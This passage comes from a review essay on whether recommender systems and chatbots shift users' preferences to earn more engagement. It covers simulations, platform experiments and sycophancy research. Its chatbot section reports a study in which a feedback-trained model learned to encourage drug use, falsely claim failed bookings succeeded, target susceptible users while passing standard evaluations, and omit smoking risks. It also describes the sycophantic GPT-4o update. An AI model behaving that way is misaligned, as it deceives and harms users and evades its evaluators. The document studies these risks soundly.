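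In *Exposure to extremely partisan news from the other political side* (2022), researchers paid liberals to read sites such as Breitbart and conservatives to read sites such as Mother Jones, and found little evidence that either group moved further from the other side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. The researchers cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which meant users saw more from the other side. None of the eight attitudes they measured changed detectably.

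Bowles and colleagues ran a longer experiment in Türkiye with 4,720 participants, most of whom followed an assigned news outlet for seven months. Government supporters who followed anti-government outlets became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the ruling party. Opponents who followed pro-government outlets became 5 points more likely to say so. After four months, those opponents viewed the ruling party somewhat more negatively than before, but this backlash had reversed by the end. This pattern does not fit a rule in which every opposing item permanently strengthens the user's loyalty.

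The tone of the content may explain some of the disagreement. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people about the political issues that mattered most to them and used a language model to write arguments against their positions. Short, neutral arguments for and against did not polarise people, and longer counterarguments made their attitudes somewhat weaker. Attitudes became more extreme only when the arguments harshly attacked the person's position. Velez and Liu also review failed attempts to reproduce the "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. One set of experiments tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people without finding it. *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025) found that people who learned facts for and against their own view became more moderate, and remained so a month later.

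So the polarising rule is implausible for ordinary news from the other side, though it could hold for abuse. A recommender could still use the rule if most of the opposing posts available to it were hostile, but it would have to select the hostile posts rather than just any "right-wing" or "left-wing" ones. The second claim, that stronger views lead to more clicks on one's own side, is plausible, but none of these experiments shows that people who became more partisan also became more profitable to a platform.

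Even if the rule is wrong, recommenders could tamper with users in other ways. Suppose that people's views become stronger when they see content they already agree with. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates this with 100 users over 30 steps. The recommender shows users content that matches their opinions, and the population polarises, though more slowly if the recommender occasionally shows them something different. Under this rule the recommender would not need a second phase in which it gives up clicks, because the content that changes users is also the content they like best at the time. An observer could easily mistake it for a recommender that was only giving users what they wanted, so the comparison with a policy trained on unchanging users would matter more than in the original experiment.

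### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

There is no known replication of the Q-learning experiment from 2025 or 2026. Recent models have instead changed the assumptions about users.

The simulated users of Kasirzadeh and Evans never notice what is happening to them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) considers people who do. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the platform keeps recommending content at u_0 to someone whose original opinion is x_0. If the person always clicks, their opinion approaches

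ηx_0 + (1 − η)u_0,

where η measures how firmly they hold on to their original opinion. Someone who starts at −1, with η = 0.4, and sees only content at +1 ends up at 0.2, slightly in favour of what they used to oppose. If the person gradually uses the platform less, their opinion returns to −1. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, find conditions under which people are better off adjusting how much they follow recommendations, even though they then see less content. Users like these would make tampering more expensive, because a recommender that pushed too hard would lose clicks. They have to notice the drift, though, and the users in these models know their original opinion exactly.

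*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) used language models instead of simple simulated users. Networks of 100 of these agents became more polarised when the researchers added a recommender than when agents interacted only with their neighbours. The increase was 0.05 to 0.12 on the paper's measure, depending on the type of recommender. But the recommenders also showed the agents more content, and the differences shrank when the researchers matched the number of items each agent saw. Some of the apparent effect therefore came from the amount of content rather than from how the recommender selected it.

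## Simulated recommenders that move users to profitable preferences

In the polarisation experiment, the recommender gained because partisan users clicked more. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, it gains when users' choices become steadier. The simulated users help change their own preferences by adopting tastes that suit the content they expect to see.

### Tastes on a circle

A user's preference state θ_t is a direction on a circle, and so is every item of content. If a user with preference state θ_t picks an item at angle x, the engagement is cos(x − θ_t). Engagement is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item 90° away and −1 for an item on the opposite side. An interaction lasts ten steps, so total engagement lies between −10 and 10. Most users' preferences start near 130°.

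At each step, the recommender picks one of six slates. Each slate is a distribution of content centered on a different angle, with a standard deviation of 60°. The user then picks an item by the logit choice rule, adjusted for how common each item is on the slate. The user has to pick something and cannot leave.

How steadily users choose, β, depends on their taste. It has two peaks, β = 1 at 80° and β = 4 at 270°. Users at 270° are easier to please. If a slate covered all directions equally, the choice rule would give them an average engagement of about 0.86 per step, compared with about 0.45 for users at 80°. On a slate centred on the user's own taste, the averages would be about 0.89 and 0.74.

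### Users who choose their own tastes

The rule for how tastes change comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that people partly choose the worldview by which they judge their experiences. Someone who considers a new worldview anticipates what they would do under it, and values that action at

(1 − λ) × its value under the new worldview + λ × its value under the present one.

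The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a low λ has a flexible mindset, and someone with λ close to 1 judges a possible future almost entirely by their present views.

Suppose Bob could choose whether the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Under the formula, staying as he is would be worth 10 per step to him. Converting and watching conspiracy content would be worth 100(1 − λ) − 100λ, or 100 − 200λ, which is more than 10 only if λ is below 0.45. At λ = 0.9, it would be worth −80 per step. Real-time reward scores every step after the conversion by Bob's new preferences alone, which amounts to setting λ to 0 and treating him as perfectly flexible, whether or not he is.

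Bernheim and colleagues prove that a person whose preferences are as opposed as Bob's either switches completely at once or never switches. If the new worldview makes every action more satisfying, the person may instead move towards it in stages. If the person would take the same action under every worldview, they immediately adopt the one that rates that action highest, as long as the weight on the new worldview is above zero.

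They also consider a temporary ban on the action that a person prefers. If the ban lasts long enough, the person adopts the other worldview straight away and keeps it after the ban ends. The robot that blocked the plates in Overcooked used a similar method. In this model, a recommender that withheld someone's favourite content for long enough could then make it available again, because the person would no longer want it.

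Carroll and colleagues adapt the rule to a feed. After each slate, users expect later slates to contain mostly whatever was most common on it. The paper models this expectation by cubing the proportions on the slate and rescaling them, which narrows a spread of 60° to about 35°. Users then tend to choose a taste that scores well on the feed they expect, with λ = 0.9.

Users' tastes can still change at that λ, because users must pick something from every slate. If they expect a narrow range of content, they will end up with much the same items whatever taste they adopt, so all the tastes they could adopt are nearly equal by the standard of their present one. The remaining 10% of the weight then favours learning to like the content they expect.

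### One step ahead or ten

Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The one-step and long-horizon versions used the same code, with discount factors of 0 and 0.99 respectively. The table gives average totals over 1,000 interactions. Three columns score the same chosen items by different tastes: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them content at random. The last column is the sum of these three scores, apart from rounding.

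| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the one-step version by gathering users' preferences around 270°. Someone who started at 130° would score an item at 270° at −0.77, and someone whose taste had drifted to 80° would score it at −0.98. Users therefore ended up with content that suited them well at the time, but that they would have disliked with their original preferences or with the ones they would otherwise have developed.

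The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far, despite having no reason to shape their future tastes. Carroll and colleagues don't say why, but the rule governing the simulated users may explain it. A slate close to a user's current taste earns the recommender the most immediate reward, and it also leads the user to expect a narrow feed of similar content and adjust to it. If a user's taste wanders towards 270°, their choices become steadier, which makes the new taste more rewarding to keep, and the recommender then shows content close to it.

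Random recommendations don't lead users to expect any particular kind of content, because cubing an even spread leaves it even. Users drift mostly towards 80°, the nearer of the two peaks.

The one-step recommender's shifts in users' preferences were not profitable, since its engagement rose from 5.71 to 6.20 with the penalty. The exact increase may not mean much, because Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised version's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

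### The penalty

Carroll and colleagues list a few changes of taste that they consider "safe", meaning unlikely to be especially harmful, and penalise departures from them, without trying to say which changes are good. One is no change. Another is the change that would occur under random recommendations, which they call a natural preference shift. Ideally, they would use the tastes someone would develop if they knew all the content and fully controlled their own development. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, because the recommender at least does not choose what the user sees.

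For a safe path of tastes θ^safe, the departure is

D = Σ_t E[cos(x_t − θ_t) − cos(x_t − θ_t^safe)],

where x_t is the item that the user picks at step t. D is large when users enjoy their items much more than they would have with the safe tastes. The training objective is total engagement minus ν₁ times the departure from the initial tastes and ν₂ times the departure from the tastes under random recommendations.

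Both departures contain the engagement term, so the objective simplifies. When ν₁ and ν₂ are both one third, the values Carroll and colleagues used, it becomes one third of the sum of engagement and the other two scores. The penalised recommenders were therefore trained to maximise that sum, which is the last column of the table. The long-horizon recommender's 16.05 shows that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the sum measures what is good for users.

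The penalty can also miss large changes in taste. Suppose a user's taste moves from 130° to 70° and they pick an item at 100°. The item is 30° from both tastes and scores 0.87 under each. D, the departure from the initial taste, is therefore zero despite the 60° shift, because it measures only how much the chosen items' scores differ between the two tastes.

D can be negative. The penalised long-horizon recommender's content suited users' initial tastes (a score of 6.21) better than the tastes they had at the time (5.28). Carroll and colleagues warn that a system optimised only for initial tastes would have an incentive to keep people from changing, and they include the other scores partly to prevent this. In these results, initial tastes still had the most influence.

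The penalised version got 8% less engagement than the ordinary one-step recommender and 30% less than the unpenalised long-horizon one. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but a platform that had already seen the gains from long-horizon training would be giving up quite a lot.

### Estimating tastes that nobody can observe

A platform does not know its users' tastes, so it cannot compute these scores directly. Carroll and colleagues propose learning a model of the users from records of slates and choices. They trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on 7,500 simulated interactions. The network takes as input what a user has seen and picked, and outputs probabilities for their next taste. The choice rule turns these into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network to assign the actual pick a higher probability.

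Before any real user sees a new recommender, a designer can use the network to forecast how users' tastes would change under it. The designer lets the recommender choose a slate, samples a pick from the network, adds both to the user's history and repeats. In the simulation, the network predicted users' next tastes almost as well as an exact calculation based on the true rules. It also made penalised training possible without access to the true users. A long-horizon recommender trained on the network scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 when Carroll and colleagues ran it on the true users, close to the results in the table.

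The network was less reliable as a warning system. It estimated that the unpenalised long-horizon recommender would score 2.05 by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations, but the true score was −1.09. Although the network still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, a designer who looked only at the 2.05 estimate would have missed that users were getting content they would otherwise have disliked.

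The test conditions also favoured the method. The training data came from recommenders that acted largely at random, so it covered users' responses to many kinds of slate, whereas a platform's logs come mostly from recommenders that were trying to please people. The method also requires the designer to know the rule by which users choose. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong rule made the network worse at predicting choices, which a platform could at least notice.

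### Learning to look ahead by accident

The one-step recommender's discount factor of 0 was meant to stop it from planning. Krueger and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail with some training methods. They devised two tasks so simple that a learner able to discover a hidden incentive would almost certainly act on it.

In one task, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error at any single step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions to reduce the present error, almost never learned to do this.

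Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. Learners that happened to predict too high faced an easier task, so they did better in the comparison and were copied. With large populations, the learners often came to use this trick, although each was still trained only to reduce its present error.

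The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 points per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should still defect, because defecting always gives a higher immediate reward. Population-based training again produced agents that cooperated.

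Q-learning did the same in three of five runs, with a discount factor of 0 and no population. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. It credits its current action with the reward from its previous one, so it comes to rate cooperation about as highly as defection. A one-step recommender could make the same mistake. If it has shown a user political content for weeks and the user now clicks on more of it, the recommender may rate that content highly without separating the effect of today's recommendations from the effect of earlier ones.

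Krueger and colleagues also used population-based training in their toy news recommender, with 20 recommenders that they compared every ten steps. Because the method also made the recommenders more accurate, the researchers compared the changes in users at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users when accuracy was above 60%, and with smaller changes when it was below 60%. They conclude that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

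*Context swapping* was an attempt to remove the effect by moving each learner between copies of the environment. If a learner makes its current environment easier, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. This brought behaviour in the two simple tasks close to normal, except for some cooperation when populations were small and comparisons were frequent. It did not work well in the news recommender.

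### Feedback without planning

A recommender won't necessarily find an incentive to make its users easier to please, even by accident. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user with an interest score, μ, for each of 100 items. The recommender shows five items at each step, and the user clicks on each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click changes the item's μ by δ, a fixed amount for each item between −0.01 and 0.01. If the user doesn't click, μ changes by −δ.

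When δ is positive, interest reinforces itself. Suppose an item has a δ of 0.01 and starts at μ = 1, so the user clicks on it 73% of the time. If the recommender shows it at every step, the click probability typically rises to about 96% after 300 steps. If an item starts with a low μ, interest typically falls until the user never clicks on it. When δ is negative, each click lowers the user's interest and each refusal raises it, so μ tends to return to zero. Under the rule used by Jiang and colleagues, interest therefore grows or falls without limit only if δ is positive, although they state that this happens for every item.

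They compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps:

- The random recommender ignores the user's interests.
- The "oracle" knows the interests exactly and shows the five highest.
- Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method are two standard algorithms that learn from clicks while trying out uncertain items.
- The "optimal oracle" shows the five items with the highest δ.

Users' interests drifted from their starting point under all five recommenders, fastest under the optimal oracle and slowest under random recommendations. Under every recommender except the random one, both the content shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. The ordinary oracle and the two learning algorithms show the user what they like or seem to like, and the user comes to like it more, even though none of the three selects items in order to change the user's interests.

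Only the optimal oracle selects items for their effect on interests. Jiang and colleagues say it also maximises long-run clicks, but this doesn't fit their results. It maximises change in the user's interests regardless of their present level, so it keeps showing some items after the user has come to dislike them.

Knowing users' interests better does not stop a recommender from changing them. The ordinary oracle knows those interests perfectly and still changes them faster than the two learning algorithms do. Adding a little random noise to its choices speeds up the change, because the oracle then happens to choose items with a higher δ, but larger amounts of noise slow it down.

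Adding new content helped more. When the number of available items grew by five per step, the random recommender and the two learning algorithms stopped driving interests to extremes, but both oracles continued to.

These results also weaken the case for treating random recommendations as a neutral baseline. Random recommendations moved interests in this simulation, and in the one by Carroll and colleagues they moved users from around 130° towards 80°. The second change is called natural mostly because no recommender selected the content. Users who searched for content on their own might have ended up with different preferences.

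### What the modeller puts in

Simulations are good for comparing algorithms. Carroll and colleagues tested a one-step and a long-horizon recommender on the same simulated users, so the difference in the recommenders' effects came from the discount factor. For the same reason, Krueger and colleagues can attribute the extra change in their experiment to population-based training.

But the modellers built the profit from changing users into the simulation, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that not every real setting will offer it. If β were the same everywhere on the circle, tastes would be almost equally easy to please, and moving people would gain almost nothing. If the two peaks swapped places, the most profitable taste would lie at 80°, where users drift under random recommendations anyway. The long-horizon recommender might then only speed up a change that the penalty counts as safe.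 All three versions are equally easy to program, so finding the incentive in one of them doesn't show how common it is on real platforms.

Treating users as passive is another modeling choice. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people say they strategically adjust what they consume from recommenders. They also cite hedonic adaptation, the idea that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. If tastes behave the same way, any profit from changing them would be temporary.

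Language models might make simulations less dependent on such choices, because the modeller can describe a person and let the model respond instead of writing a rule for how tastes change. *Agent4Rec* and *RecAgent*, two early systems that do this, were both used to study filter bubbles, though *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) calls these attempts limited in depth. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what they have seen. They interact repeatedly with both traditional recommenders and newer generative ones. The paper measures how varied the recommended content is and how concentrated the recommender's internal codes for items become. Both are properties of the recommender, so they could change without any change in what the users want.

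Simulated users of this kind do not yet seem to change as people do. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) observe in *PsyBer-Agent* that they generally respond realistically in the short term but miss fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. Their system adds three hidden states that evolve over time and fits them to real interaction logs. It behaved more like real users than language models given only a prompt did. But the hidden states bring back the modeller's assumptions about what changes inside a person, and a good match with clicks does not confirm those assumptions, since different preferences can produce the same choices.

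*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares its simulated users with real experiments on food recommendations, and lists lasting changes in preferences among the features still to be added. It describes these changes as especially important when developers use a simulator to train recommenders that influence users over time. If the simulated users' tastes never change, a recommender trained on them could look harmless. If their tastes change in ways that people's don't, the recommender could learn to exploit a quirk of the language model simulating them that no real user shares.

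## Evidence from deployed recommenders and chatbots

Only experiments on people can show whether deployed systems change what real users want. Three claims are easily confused. A video app may satisfy a man's existing taste for cookery by showing him more cookery videos. It may give him a taste for cookery that he did not have before. Or it may give him that taste because cookery fans watch more and its training rewarded the extra watching. To establish the third claim, researchers would have to show that his taste changed, that the change increased the app's reward, and that the app would have behaved differently if the change had not increased its reward.

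### Feeds and political attitudes

The clearest evidence that a commercial feed changes opinions comes from an experiment on X. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they had.

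| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, but switching it off did not. People who gained the algorithm became slightly more conservative, moving 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions. Neither their party allegiance nor their *affective polarisation* (the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the other one) changed detectably.

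The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media, and some users responded by following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains the asymmetry, because people keep following those accounts after the algorithm is switched off. The two groups may also have already differed, since the algorithmic feed was X's default and the chronological users had opted out of it. Such persistence would help explain an earlier result from Facebook and Instagram, where academics working with Meta replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes did not change detectably.

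The X experiment is good evidence that a feed changed opinions, and some evidence that it changed what people chose to see. It doesn't show that conservative users were worth more to X. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who were switched to the algorithmic feed, but a feed that selects engaging posts would raise engagement even if nobody's opinions changed.

An experiment on three platforms gives more direct evidence on whether polarised users are profitable. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' default rankings with five alternatives. Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from credible outlets.

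On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Seven of the ten prespecified outcomes, including well-being, news knowledge and empathy with the other party, showed no significant effect. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. An earlier experiment on X tested a different intervention, moving polarising posts down the feed, and narrowed the gap by 2.1 degrees in ten days. Six months of milder feeds did not produce a larger change.

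Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If hostility towards the other party reliably made people more profitable, a feed that reduced it should have lowered use on every platform. The posts changed along with the people, so the differences in use can't be attributed to the change in people alone. Still, the results give little support to the polarisation simulation's assumption that more partisan users always click more on their own side's content.

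### Feeds and tastes

Fewer experiments have looked for changes in people's taste in content than in their opinions, such as those about Ukraine. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment in which Spotify gave some users personalised podcast recommendations for a time and then stopped. Afterwards, the researchers could not detect any lasting effect on how much these users listened or how varied their listening was, so the recommendations had apparently not changed what people looked for on their own.

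Porcaro and Gómez (2022), in the longitudinal study *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, found signs that diverse recommendations made participants more open to electronic music, a genre they did not know or like particularly well, and weakened some of the stereotypes they associated with it. This supports the claim that recommendations can change tastes. But the researchers set the level of diversity themselves, so no system was rewarded for the change.

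Even a lasting change in what people watch does not necessarily mean that their tastes have changed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities told users to go to bed. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

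Luo and colleagues explain this by arguing that some users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had shown them too few to detect it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more of the same. On this account, it got better at satisfying preferences that people already had. As support, the researchers point to changes in the categories of video that users saw, and to differences between users who had seen much or little celebrity content before. I find their explanation plausible, but a week of celebrity videos might instead have given people a taste for more. It is hard to distinguish a preference that nobody had yet observed from one that the first few videos created.

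The recommender had not chosen the campaign, so under either explanation it did not change people in order to earn more. But the experiment shows that training on data from a campaign against late-night use can lead a recommender to increase that use.

### Long-horizon training on large platforms

Several large platforms have published papers about training that credits a recommendation with later rewards, although most of them describe fairly short horizons.

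YouTube has the longest public record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 recommender, only one component of YouTube's recommendation system, that was trained with reinforcement learning to choose from about a million videos. Its engineers judged it by how long users spent watching. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live YouTube test that compared a system maximising cumulative engagement over a limited number of days with the production system, which considered only immediate engagement.

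Google has since gone from testing to launching a system on YouTube's watch page, home page and Shorts, described in *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). For each candidate video, the system estimates how much more reward will follow if the user clicks on it than if the user leaves the page without clicking. The reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch. The system keeps retraining on the past few days of user histories, which its own rankings helped produce. Carroll and colleagues showed that this cycle of prediction and retraining can make a ranking system optimise for the long term. The first version raised the platform's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a later refinement raised it by a further 0.66%.

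The recommender in *RecoMind* has a much shorter horizon. It optimises a single session with a discount factor of 0.75, so a reward ten videos later has only about 6% of its full weight. At that discount factor, with the losses and gains from Bob's case, changing a user would increase the total discounted reward only if it took no more than two recommendations. The recommender also trained on simulated users whose recent viewing changed during a session but whose recorded long-term interests stayed fixed, so it could not learn how to change those interests.

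In a test covering 40 million users, it nevertheless increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a recommender that considered only the immediate reward. A large gain from looking ahead therefore does not by itself show that a system has changed its users' tastes.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained on the long-run value of interactions between a viewer and the author of a video. When the company gave it to 20% of users of its short-video feed for two months, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On a live-streaming feed, where viewers can send authors gifts, total revenue rose by 38.64%. A system trained this way could be rewarded for turning casual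 viewers into devoted fans, but these figures could look the same if it had only introduced people to authors they were always going to like.

Pinterest's engineers have been more explicit about the change they look for in users. Training directly on whether people return is difficult because returns are infrequent and delayed, and it is hard to know which recommendation caused them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* therefore looks for earlier behaviour that predicts returning. The engineers studied people who had been active on at most one day a week and looked for what preceded a rise to at least three days a week for two weeks. About 4% made that transition. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth were good predictors of it, while light browsing across many categories predicted a lower chance of it once the engineers controlled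 for how much people had seen.

Pinterest is trying to turn occasional visitors into frequent ones, and it rewards its recommender for user behaviour associated with that change. The analysis doesn't show whether users developed new tastes or a habit of visiting, and some people who explored in depth may have been about to become regular users anyway.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

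Many chat services let users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a chatbot can earn approval much as a recommender earns clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot to maximise this feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, then collected another batch.

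In the conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, asked about politics, or requested a booking that the chatbot had to make with a tool that always failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft, to agree with extreme political views and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

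At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic when someone is asking for help with an addiction. The researchers therefore made most of them reward honest advice. Even when only 2% still rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from details of their background. It encouraged them and gave everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity hardly differed from the original model's, so a developer who relied on these tests could have missed the problem. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

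Most of these results involve exploiting weaknesses users already had, such as wanting encouragement to take drugs and rewarding the chatbot for it. The fourth situation comes closer to the central worry, that a system will change people to make them easier to please. In this simulation, a user asks whether he should try smoking. Users who try it enjoy it and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who tried smoking. This had no obvious immediate drawback for the chatbot and led to higher ratings from those users afterwards.

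Here a system changes people because the change is rewarded, but the people are simulated. Williams and colleagues built the link between the harmful act and the higher ratings into the simulation, and they call this set-up unrealistic. They also trained over horizons of up to ten steps and did not find much more harmful behaviour than with one or two. They suspect that their training was too unstable at longer horizons to find better strategies, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger method would do.

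### The flattering GPT-4o update

In the best-known case from a deployed chatbot, real users supplied the ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Excessive agreement or flattery of this kind is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

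OpenAI explains what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much.

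The ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users tried it before the launch and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release even when users' ratings are good. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

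The episode supports the claim that training on approval can make a system satisfy the preferences people already have, at least for the moment, since a thumbs-up rates a single reply. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to make people like flattery more, and the update was available for only a few days.

### Do flattering chatbots change what people want?

People often like sycophantic chatbots, even when the flattery impairs their judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic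 one rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy because users like it, and that users' ratings can strengthen it through training. The GPT-4o episode fits their argument. Their experiments show that flattery pleases people and changes how they see a particular quarrel, but a single conversation cannot show whether people develop a preference for flattery.

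The largest of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 participants for three weeks. Most discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had no chatbot. Participants generally still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one.

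That could have a simpler explanation than a change in what people want. Each person was asked about the particular chatbot they had been using, and some may just have had a better one. The difference also appeared early and stayed about the same, whereas a growing taste for agreement should have widened it.

Another result is harder to explain in this way. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social life (5.51 points compared with 5.70), even though they spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral chatbot did. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the drop was related to how close the chatbot came to matching other people at making users feel understood, which suggests that the chatbot raised the standard by which users judged their friends. In a separate study with 592 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people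 expect that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort.

These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers found no significant effect on people's intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. If the chatbot did raise people's standards, it made them harder for their friends to please. A company could gain if people then turned to its chatbot instead of their friends, but the researchers did not find that people withdrew from others. The researchers had also fixed the chatbot's behaviour with prompts, so no training process was selecting for such a change.

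Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people briefly try all three kinds of chatbot. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not because its advice was more useful. This is evidence that people already like affirmation. To show that flattery makes them like it more, researchers would have to offer the same choice before and after weeks of flattery, and compare the results with those of people who had used a neutral chatbot.

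People may come to want contact with companion chatbots more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested this in a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by adjusting the model's internal activity. At one extreme it was warm and talked about its supposed feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal.

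In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell and ratings of the others rose. A company that trained its chatbot on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people would enjoy a relationship-seeking version a month later.

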